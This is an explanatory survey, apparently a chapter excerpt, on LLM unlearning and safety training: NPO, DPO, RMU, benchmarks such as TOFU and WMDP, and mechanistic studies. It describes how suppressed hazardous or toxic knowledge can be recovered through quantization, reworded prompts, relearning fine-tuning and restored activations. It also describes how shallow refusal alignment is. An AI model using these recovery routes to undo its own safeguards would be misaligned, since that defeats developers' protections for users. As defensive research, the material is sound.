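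Model utility, TOFU's measure of general ability, is the harmonic mean of nine scores. These come from applying three metrics (the probability of the correct answer, word overlap, and a rescaled truth ratio) to each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors, and world facts. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.48, while the ordinary average is 0.81.

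TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, tests whether a model can forget facts about particular people, which is a different task from making it stop writing harmful text. They left alignment with human values out of the benchmark. They tried four simple methods, and none made the model forget meaningfully while keeping it usable. They also tried the original DPO loss, found it unstable, and used ordinary fine-tuning toward answers like "I do not know the answer" instead.

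### NPO's results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs, alone and with a retain loss. They compared it with gradient ascent and DPO, each with and without added terms to protect other knowledge, and with fine-tuning toward "I don't know" combined with a retain loss. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO versions had a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed this threshold while largely preserving model utility.

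Each method is plotted at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, averaged over five runs. This favors unstable methods, which may score well briefly before catastrophic collapse, so it makes NPO's lead more convincing. NPO's forget quality also levelled off after several epochs, while gradient ascent's peak was brief. This matters in practice because a developer without a retrained model can't compute forget quality, and so couldn't tell when to stop gradient ascent.

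NPO with a retain loss was also the only method to pass the threshold at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was only about 0.001 with the standard weights. After Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the retain loss, forget quality passed 0.05 at both 50% and 90%, with model utility above 0.55. These results come from one model family and one kind of data, and tuning and testing used the same benchmark.

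Models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions. Models trained with DPO, or trained to answer "I don't know", tended to give that reply to commonsense questions as well. Zhang and colleagues concede that such answers may be tolerable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable content. When a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals are intended, and the problem is that they spread to harmless questions.

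### Penalizing only some of the words

Zhou and colleagues argue that NPO harms general ability because it makes common words less likely. In the answer "The author was born in Lisbon", only "Lisbon" reveals the fact, while "was born in" also belongs in answers about authors the model should remember. Applying NPO only to the words that reveal the fact reduced the harm but didn't prevent it.

Their explanation for the remaining damage is that softmax offers two ways to make a token less likely. Training can lower that token's score, or it can raise the scores of other tokens and so distort the rest of the distribution. Their method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), tries to close off the second route by working on scores instead of probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of the $i$-th of $m$ unwanted tokens, the forgetting part of the loss is

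$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i^{\theta}\big)\right)\right]$$

A second term is the ordinary prediction error on the common words in the same answer, which keeps them likely. In theory, training could reduce the first term without changing any probabilities, by lowering the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary by the same amount. In the experiments, TPO does change the model's answers, so training evidently does more than this.

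The method also requires marking the unwanted words, which Zhou and colleagues did with ChatGPT for TOFU. The Harry Potter books in MUSE were too long for that, so the researchers used DistilBERT, a small model that predicts hidden words. They hid each word in turn and marked it as common if DistilBERT predicted it correctly, and as unwanted otherwise.

On the 10% TOFU task, Zhou and colleagues report that TPO kept 70% utility and had the highest forget quality of the methods they compared. But they added a retain loss to the competing methods only on MUSE, so the TOFU comparison leaves out the version of NPO that had worked best for Zhang and colleagues. MUSE gives a fairer comparison. These are the results for the news articles, with a retain loss added to both methods:

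| | Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Privacy score (ideal is 0) | Questions about kept material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | −99.8 | 54.6 |
| Retrained model | 19.8 | 31.7 | 0 | 55.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 45.0 | 109.6 | 42.4 |
| TPO | 29.4 | 54.7 | −6.1 | 43.7 |

TPO nearly matched the retrained model on privacy, so an outsider could barely tell that the articles had been in the training data. But it scored only 1.3 points higher than NPO on the knowledge to be kept, and it could still answer most of the questions that the original model could about the articles it was meant to forget. Token selection looks better on the Harry Potter books, where TPO scored 40.2 on material to be kept and NPO scored 10.6, though SimNPO scored 52.7 without selecting tokens. When Zhou and colleagues removed the retain loss, the scores for kept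 knowledge fell to zero on both tasks for both TPO and NPO.

Selecting tokens makes most sense when the unwanted information is contained in a few words, such as a name or a birthplace. But the steps of a dangerous procedure may consist almost entirely of ordinary words, and the harm lies in their combination. Zhou and colleagues treat removing hazardous knowledge as a separate line of research.

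### Where NPO ranks in later comparisons

NPO no longer leads every comparison, and its rank depends heavily on what the score includes. In the 2025 ranking of eight methods by Dorna and colleagues, SimNPO came first. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a model so that its activations on unwanted text move toward a random vector, was a close second. NPO tied with two other methods for fourth, just ahead of a version of DPO that uses "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

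Both NPO and DPO did badly because their privacy scores were only 0.06, which may not matter to a developer who wants to suppress harmful instructions. The last column below recomputes the overall score, a harmonic mean, without privacy:

| Method | Forgetting | General ability | Overall score | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
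| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The order almost reverses. Gradient ascent with a retain loss moves from last to first, and SimNPO drops below both NPO and DPO. A model can raise its forgetting score by going far beyond the retrained model, which scores 0.31, so ranking first doesn't make gradient ascent the best choice. A developer has to decide whether over-forgetting is a fault before using the overall ranking to pick a method.

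*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared six methods on all three TOFU tasks under the same evaluation. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, another preference-based method, had the strongest forget quality and kept model utility fairly stable. RMU's forgetting was more variable. Two methods that use prompts instead of retraining the weights got much worse as the forget set grew, although they had done well on the measures their developers chose.

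*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses TOFU, applying it to a series of removal requests. It selects each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and model utility after the last request, which rules out settings that ruin the model or barely make it forget.

### Free answers about hazardous biology

The comparison of twelve methods by Fan, Wang and colleagues is the one closest to harmful text. It uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget texts on biosecurity, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They chose WMDP partly because it starts from an ordinary model, whereas TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune a model on the material it must later forget. That fine-tuning alone noticeably reduced the model's ability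 to follow instructions.

NPO and RMU looked equally successful on the multiple-choice WMDP questions, with accuracies of 28% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Fan, Wang and colleagues then had the models write free-form answers and used a separate model to check whether each contained the correct answer. They put two examples before each question to show the expected format, so that a model wouldn't fail merely because the task was unclear.

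| Model | Share of free answers containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 |

The low scores of NPO and SimNPO suggest that they removed almost everything, though a model that no longer writes sentences can also score low. When asked about a risk of synthesizing viral genomes, the NPO model repeated one meaningless fragment. The RMU model's answer was also useless, but it was made of English words. The models' internal scores for the letters A, B, C and D are consistent with this difference, since NPO had pushed all four to similarly low values, while RMU had mostly changed their order. The NPO model also lost more general knowledge, scoring 46% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 60% for RMU. The gap between the two families of methods was even wider on free-form tests of instruction following and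 arithmetic.

The model therefore didn't produce the fluent wrong answers on this task that Zhang and colleagues saw on TOFU. The difference may come from the retain sets. TOFU's retain set contains questions and answers in the same style as the forgotten ones, so training on it teaches the model how to phrase a wrong answer. General Wikipedia text doesn't teach the model how to phrase answers to questions about viruses.

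DPO failed in a different way. GPT-4o turned the biosecurity texts into questions and answers for its training pairs, with a refusal as the preferred response. The trained model still picked the correct multiple-choice answer more often than models trained with most other methods, as expected if DPO had taught it to decline open questions without changing much of what it knew. Its instruction following and arithmetic stayed close to the original model's, and it ranked first among the refusal-based methods. It may have kept its arithmetic ability, despite DPO's excessive "I don't know" answers on TOFU, because arithmetic problems look much less like the training questions than simple questions of fact do.

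RMU ranked first on average across forgetting and general ability, both tested with multiple-choice and free-answer questions. SimNPO was the best of the NPO-based methods. NPO's nonsensical answers may be acceptable for a service that must never reveal the material, but a user with a legitimate biology question would get them too.

### Low scores and remaining knowledge

A score describes a model's behavior only on the prompts tested. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. A developer can add reworded questions to the test but can't include every possible rewording.

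Dorna and colleagues tested how well the measures detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on the TOFU material in various forms and 30 on similar data without it, then counted how often each measure ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it. Word overlap with the correct answer ranked 79% of these pairs correctly, and the truth ratio 95%. The most reliable measure overall was extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest. It measures the weakness seen in the lock example, where supplying "Insert" brought back the remaining words. However, none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning, which can stop a measure from detecting a fact it would otherwise pick up.

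Fan, Wang and colleagues report a case where NPO seems to have suppressed knowledge without erasing it. After NPO training on the Harry Potter books, a model scored 2.1 on questions about them. When they rounded its weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, the score rose to 30.3. Zhou and colleagues measured almost the same score, 30.1, for a model retrained without the books, which presumably knew the stories from pretraining. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so the weights must have held enough to answer these questions even when the score was 2.1. On WMDP, the same rounding left the NPO model's accuracy at 28%, which is compatible with either erasure or suppression strong enough to survive rounding.

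## Studies of weights and activations after training

The 4-bit rounding test showed that an NPO-trained model still had some knowledge of Harry Potter, but not where that knowledge was or why the model had stopped expressing it. To investigate such questions, researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after training.

### Reading and changing activations

As a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the stream is the hidden embedding from which the model computes its token scores.

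An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when the neuron responds, and a value vector $v_i$, which is what it adds to the stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. Suppose the inner product of the neuron's value vector with the unembedding of a swear word is 2. Ignoring any effect on later layers, if the activation falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the word's score falls by 2 even if the value vector doesn't change. This divides the word's odds relative to an unaffected word by about 7.

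A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as toxic or not toxic, from a weighted sum of activations. Its weights form a vector that points in the direction that makes the label more likely. Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with values from another model or another run. The change in the output shows what those activations contribute.

### DPO and toxic language in GPT-2

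Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these tools to find out how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic, meaning less likely to write insults and obscenities. GPT-2 medium is a small and now very old model with 24 layers and about 98,000 MLP neurons. They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments with toxicity labels, and it classified 94% of new comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The closest of these mostly promoted swear words and insults.

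To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, they subtracted one of them from the residual stream at the last layer. An automated toxicity detector scored the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, and the average score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

The DPO dataset contained 24,576 pairs. Each pair had a Wikipedia sentence as the prompt, GPT-2's ordinary continuation as the preferred response, and a continuation steered toward toxicity as the dispreferred one. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

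Lee and colleagues found that training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before training, where 1 means the same direction. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 can still differ by 14% of that length, but the paper also reports an average norm difference below 0.00001 for everything except the unembeddings, so the actual changes were probably much smaller. The toxic value vectors were also essentially unchanged, but their activations dropped.

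Lee and colleagues trace this drop to an offset in the residual stream. DPO shifted the stream in a consistent direction, out of the region where the toxic neurons' key vectors respond. The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, most of which moved in the opposite direction to the shift. These changes could still produce the shift because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a change by a negative activation reverses its direction, so each neuron makes a small contribution along the shift, and thousands of these contributions add up.

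They were also able to restore the toxic behavior, which confirms that DPO had not removed the capacity for it.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works by lowering the activations of the toxic neurons, then lowering them directly in the original model should have a similar effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same 24,576 training pairs. In each original model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe and set their activations to the average values they had after DPO. They left all other neurons unchanged.

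This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The table gives the toxicity scores, along with the result of patching four much larger groups of neurons. (The scores come from a different detector, so those for GPT-2 are not comparable with the ones above.)

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
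| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 | 117% |

When Yang and colleagues narrowed the set of toxic neurons to those that promote recognizably toxic tokens, between 3 and 59 per model, the share they explained was even smaller, ranging from 0.4% to 20%.

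To find the rest of the effect, they measured how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity had fallen:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{before}} v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}} v_i^{\text{after}}\right) \cdot \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Here $w$ is the probe's vector, so $\Delta_i$ is positive if the neuron pushes the stream less far in the toxic direction after DPO. This was true of 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, while the others pushed it further in that direction. The drop in toxicity is the difference between these two large and opposite sets of changes.

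The four groups divide the neurons whose contribution fell by whether their value vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations before DPO were positive or negative. Activations fell in neurons that point toward toxicity and rose in neurons that point away from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups contain 239,460 neurons, about a quarter in each, and the average activation shift was only about 0.66%.

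Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the original Llama model one after another:

| Groups patched so far | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.496 |
| Pointing toward toxicity, positive activation | 0.488 |
| Plus pointing away, negative activation | 0.465 |
| Plus pointing toward, negative activation | 0.391 |
| Plus pointing away, positive activation | 0.278 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.241 |

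Patching the last group produces the largest drop, but the first three patches have already changed the model, so the drop at each step doesn't measure how important that group is by itself. When measured with the probe, the four groups contribute about equally in this model.

Together, the four groups contain every MLP neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell and none whose contribution rose, so it is not very surprising that they reproduce DPO's effect. Patching them keeps all the changes that reduce toxicity and discards those that increase it, which also explains how the patched GPT-2 and Mistral models could become less toxic than the DPO models. The groups therefore don't identify a particular part of the network responsible for DPO's effect.

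A second experiment is more convincing because it did not use the activations after DPO. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the original model by 1% each, in whichever direction the probe marked as less toxic. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same level as after DPO. The model's Wikipedia continuations were slightly worse, with a word-overlap score of 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO and 0.225 originally. Many tiny changes in a consistent direction can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

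### Where the two studies agree and disagree

Both studies find that DPO makes very small changes to weights across much of the network and leaves the toxic value vectors in place. Both suggest that DPO's KL anchoring keeps the changes small, but this is a conjecture, and a short training run with small updates would have the same effect.

The two groups disagree about how these small changes make the text less toxic. Lee and colleagues argue that the changes keep the residual stream out of the regions that trigger the toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues find that this accounts for only a small part of the effect, even in GPT-2 medium. Both groups studied that model, so the choice of model doesn't explain their disagreement.

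The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem. A shift in the residual stream carries forward to the last layer, where it can directly lower the scores of toxic words, whether or not any toxic neuron responds to it. Lee and colleagues could then be right about the offset but overstate the role of the toxic neurons.

The dispute matters less for what survives training, because Yang and colleagues also conclude that the harmful capabilities remain, only "thinly masked". The better evidence for this is that the toxic value vectors were intact and that Lee and colleagues could bring the behavior back. Small weight changes alone would not establish it, since a small but well-coordinated change could in principle disable something important.

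### The first few tokens of a response

Other studies look at where in a response training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the pretrained models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they gave both versions the request and the answer so far, and computed the KL divergence of the chat version's next-token predictions from the pretrained model's.

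The divergence between the chat model's predictions and the pretrained model's was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. The two models' predictions were close for the later tokens.

A second experiment shows why such a small change can be enough. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained models begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had no safety training, but they had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues. So safety training only has to supply the opening words, much as a change to "Insert" was enough in the lock example.

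It is less clear how far this applies to DPO. Neither chat model was trained with DPO alone, and Qi and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit DPO well. They say that people don't write supervised fine-tuning examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They also say that in RLHF, a model that always refuses at once can hardly be penalized for the later parts of a harmful answer, because it almost never produces them. In DPO, however, the dispreferred response is typically a complete harmful answer, and the loss includes all its tokens.

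Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why DPO might concentrate on early tokens anyway. Once a response has begun as a refusal or as a harmful answer, the model can predict the rest of it with some confidence, and training has little effect on predictions that are already confident. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, then at the start of training the gradient of its next-token distribution is smaller than

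$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ bounds how strongly the token scores depend on the weights. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the factor multiplying $C$ is 0.14. The factor $1 - p$ in gradient ascent has the same effect.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements meet this condition only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But they describe the later values as around 0.5, not close to 1, and call the result a soft version of their assumption. The push on a token's score is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.9 at a probability of 0.1, so later tokens would still get more than half the push of early ones. The push on a dispreferred token also grows as the token becomes less likely. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect early tokens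 to change first than to expect later tokens to stay the same.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason, meant to apply to supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. All later predictions depend on the early tokens, so the weights that process those tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

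A direct measurement on DPO-trained models gives a more mixed picture. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without built-in safety guardrails and trained them with DPO at a beta of 0.1. They then took 200 unsafe responses from the test data and calculated how far the log-probability of each token had fallen, given the tokens before it:

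$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In these models, standard DPO affected more than the opening words. Between positions 20 and 100, it lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely.

Kumar and colleagues got a much larger effect, 9.0 nats per token, from a staged version of DPO. It trains on the pairs from easy to hard in three stages, and the current model becomes the new reference after each of the first two. Changing the reference resets every log-ratio to zero, which returns DPO's weight to 0.5 for every pair. This probably explains the larger effect. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful responses was 9.9% with the staged version and 23.5% with standard DPO.

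These results and the earlier ones can both be true because the studies measured different things. Qi and colleagues measured the whole next-token distribution in chat models, while Kumar and colleagues measured only the tokens of particular unsafe responses, which resembled the training data. A token can lose probability because the model is now more likely to stop and refuse, or because it is more likely to phrase the same instruction differently. Still, the description "a few tokens deep" fits the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested better than it fits DPO in general.

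Recent work also suggests that developers can avoid the pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as the known behavior of current models, but describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before it answers. This model's divergence from the comparison model spreads over the assessment, peaks near the point of decision and then fades. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, the divergence stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and is very low on general ones.

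These measurements are more informative when the divergence is low. If a chat model continues a harmful answer almost as the pretrained model would, it very likely still has whatever knowledge the pretrained model used. A high divergence means only that the model would now write something else, and the knowledge could have been either erased or suppressed.

### From toxic style to harmful knowledge

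The studies by Lee and Yang concern toxicity, which is mainly a style of writing. A language model can stop using toxic words and still know them, and it needs to know them to understand an insult in a prompt, so it would have been odd if DPO had deleted the value vectors that promote them. Instructions for making a toxin, by contrast, consist of connected facts about substances, quantities and the order of steps. A toxicity probe assumes that a network represents toxic language along a single direction, but there is no particular reason to think that it represents such a procedure that way.

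Even for toxicity, a single direction is a simplification. Yang and colleagues represented toxicity in GPT-2 medium with three directions and found that a value vector could point toward toxicity along one and away from it along another, so the sorting into four groups no longer worked cleanly. The toxicity studies therefore establish that DPO can change behavior while leaving the underlying capacity in place, but they don't establish that it does so for any given set of facts.

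Probes can also detect information in the activations that the model may not use. For example, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a partly written response and reads the activations at that point. The further the response has gone, the more easily a linear classifier can tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The signal is much weaker in the activations at the last word the model has generated. A model's activations can therefore contain a readable sign that a response is harmful, even if that sign is not clear at the position from which the model chooses its next word.

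To show that a model uses some piece of information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In the toxicity studies, it did. For example, when Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.335. A probe that finds nothing does not prove that the information was erased, because it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

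### Which words of the prompt matter after unlearning

Studies of unlearning deal with facts, so they come closer to the problem of harmful knowledge. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, asked whether an unlearned model still relies on the same words in a question as before. (This is a different group from the one that introduced NPO.) Their method removes one token at a time from the prompt and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. If $\ell(y \mid x)$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, the contribution of token $x_i$ is

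$$C(x_i, y) = \ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

Suppose the question is about a pay rise for nurses in Scotland, and removing "Scotland" lowers the answer's average log-probability from −0.5 to −1.7. The word's contribution is then 1.2 nats. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key tokens.

The baseline is the same model before unlearning. Zhang, Qian and colleagues compare the two sets of key tokens by cosine similarity. If each set has four tokens and they share two, for instance, the similarity is 0.5. When the similarity is above a chosen threshold, they count the model as having kept its focus. They tested six unlearning methods on news articles, the Harry Potter books and the biosecurity part of WMDP. The table shows how often the model kept its focus after NPO, with either of the two usual terms that protect other knowledge:

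| Forget set | Prediction error term: question still answered | Question no longer answered | KL term: question still answered | Question no longer answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 81.1% | 24.0% | 74.4% | 45.5% |
| Harry Potter | 33.3% | 23.5% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| WMDP biosecurity | 20.6% | 12.0% | 18.9% | 10.9% |

In every case, the model less often kept its focus on the words that support the correct answer when it could no longer answer the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting this focus.

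The figures support a weaker claim than that. "Focus" here means how the output responds to changes in the prompt, and the method doesn't examine the network's attention heads or activations. The method also finds the key tokens for whatever answer the model gives. In one example, the model said 6.5% before unlearning and 7% afterward, and the words that support a wrong answer may well differ from those that support the right one. The loss of focus could as easily be a result of forgetting as its cause. The comparison doesn't include a model retrained without the articles, which would also have to guess and might show the same pattern.

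The measure is least informative on the hazardous biology questions, where the model kept its focus only about a fifth of the time even when it still answered correctly. Zhang, Qian and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format makes the model depend less on the key words.

They also report recovering many of the lost answers by changing only the prompt. This is stronger evidence of suppression than the comparison of key tokens, because it directly tests whether the unlearned model can still produce the fact.

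### The geometry of activations after unlearning

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to detect knowledge from a model's activations, without having it generate text. They take a question with its answer and make a second version in which invented names replace the real ones, so that "Harry Potter" becomes "Alex Ryden". They run the model on both versions and subtract one set of activations from the other. Because the rest of the wording is the same, the difference should reflect what the model associates with the name.

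Their hypothesis is that these differences point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it does not. To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into ten batches and find the average direction $\hat{d}_b$ of each batch. One of their main scores is the average squared distance between these directions:

$$\text{scatter} = \text{average over pairs of batches of } \|\hat{d}_a - \hat{d}_b\|^2$$

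The score is 0 if all the batches point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles to each other.

The researchers calibrated the score on ten models, using 96 questions about Harry Potter as the known subject and 100 about TOFU's invented authors as the unknown one. Scatter was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by 1.2 on average. The gap was 18.9 standard deviations, but that is for the layer where the two subjects differed most. In a separate appendix analysis of nine models, the gap was 0.74, too small to rule out chance with so few models. When the researchers used a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through each network, the gap was 3.0. The direction of the difference seems fairly reliable, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

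The comparison may also reflect how the names were replaced, not just what the model has learned. The Harry Potter questions share one cast of characters, so the same few name changes recur, whereas the TOFU questions involve many authors, each given a different replacement name. The differences could therefore scatter more for TOFU even if the model had learned all the authors well. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that replacing names may leave traces of the words themselves. A cleaner test would take measurements for the same invented authors before and after a model learns about them.

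Their measurements after unlearning are less prone to this problem because they compare the same subject in the original and unlearned models. Peleg and colleagues applied gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO with a KL term, and RMU to three models to make each forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or William Shakespeare. A method that erased a subject should raise the scatter well above its level in the original model.

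On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent left the scatter nearly the same as before unlearning, even though the model's answers had no words in common with the correct ones. Peleg and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and DPO mainly change the model's output and leave its internal geometry for a subject largely intact. RMU, which trains the activations directly, changed the geometry more but did not erase it.

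Their version of DPO used examples from the retain set as the preferred responses, whereas the usual safety setup uses refusals, so the result may not hold for a model that has learned to refuse. They also don't place NPO on either side of this contrast in their discussion. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but usually stops sooner, so it should leave the geometry at least as intact as gradient ascent does, though this is an inference from the loss.

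Peleg and colleagues then asked whether the geometry predicts how easily someone can recover the forgotten material. Across about 45 unlearned models, prompts containing a few examples recovered less from models with higher scatter, with a rank correlation of −0.51 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order). This fits the hypothesis, although such prompts recovered very little from any of the models. Two other methods instead recovered more from models whose activations were more spread out, by related measures, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.48. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a more dispersed representation may offer more directions to exploit, but they have not tested this explanation. If it is right, a developer who sees activations scatter after unlearning cannot assume that the knowledge has become harder to recover.

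## Retraining experiments that test whether the knowledge remains

Output tests and probes can both miss knowledge that is still in the weights. To detect it, researchers can use a relearning test, in which they train an unlearned model a little further and then ask it the same questions again. If it can now answer them, and the extra training could not have taught it the answers, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

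### What a relearning test requires

Suppose a model has unlearned the names of some invented authors, and a researcher then retrains it on general instructions, such as how to write a polite letter. Nobody could guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so if the retrained model gives it, the name was still in the weights after unlearning.

Other cases are less clear. The retraining data may contain hints about the forgotten material. The model may guess correctly on a multiple-choice test. Unlearning may also have left the model refusing or writing gibberish, and retraining can then raise its score just by getting it to answer in sentences again.

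The control is a model that never learned the material. It gets the same further training and the same questions, so its score measures how much hints, guessing and better-formed answers contribute. A recovered score is evidence that the knowledge stayed in the weights only if it is higher than the control's.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If the knowledge does not return, unlearning may have erased it, but a different kind of retraining might have brought it back, or the model may be too damaged to answer any question on the subject.

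### An illustration with a gate

A made-up model with only two adjustable numbers is enough to explain why suppressed knowledge can return quickly. Let its score for a fact be

$$s = g \times k$$

where $k$ is the knowledge, meaning how strongly the weights encode the fact, and $g$ is a gate that controls whether the model expresses it. At the start $g = 1$ and $k = 5$, so the score is 5. Unlearning lowers the score to zero with some loss $L(s)$ that depends only on the score. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two numbers change at the rates

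$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -L'(s)\,k, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = -L'(s)\,g$$

Each number moves in proportion to the other, so at first the gate moves five times as fast as the knowledge. Multiplying the first equation by $g$ and the second by $k$ makes their right-hand sides equal. The squares $g^2$ and $k^2$ therefore change at the same rate, and their difference stays constant:

$$k^2 - g^2 = 25 - 1 = 24$$

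When the score reaches zero, the gate is at 0 and the knowledge is at $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. Training has removed only 2% of the knowledge, much as DPO left the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 almost unchanged.

Now suppose someone retrains the model with a constant push to raise the score. The table gives the time (in arbitrary units) until the score is back at 5, for three starting points:

| Starting model | Gate | Knowledge | Score | Time to reach a score of 5 |
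|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0 | 4.9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Suppressed further, to a negative score | −1 | 5 | −5 | 0.41 |
| Never learned the fact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

The suppressed model and the model that never learned the fact have the same score, so any loss computed from outputs is the same for both. But the suppressed model returns to a score of 5 about seven times as fast, because the large value of $k$ multiplies every small change in the gate.

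A gate may also serve more than one fact. Suppose a second fact, with a knowledge of 4, uses the same gate. Retraining on the second fact alone until its score is 4 reopens the gate to 0.97, which also returns the first fact's score to about 4.8. In the model that never learned the first fact, that fact's score stays at zero however far the gate opens.

The result depends on the starting values. If the gate had started at 5 and the knowledge at 1, the same training would have erased the knowledge and left the gate open. A strong retain loss on the second fact would also have favored erasure, because it would have held the shared gate open, so training could only reduce the knowledge. NPO's fading weight would slow the process without changing the final result. Other update rules, including the spectral updates that some removal methods use, don't necessarily keep the difference of squares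 constant. The illustration shows only that a loss on outputs doesn't determine whether training suppresses knowledge or erases it. It doesn't prove that real networks suppress it.

### Small networks with readable weights

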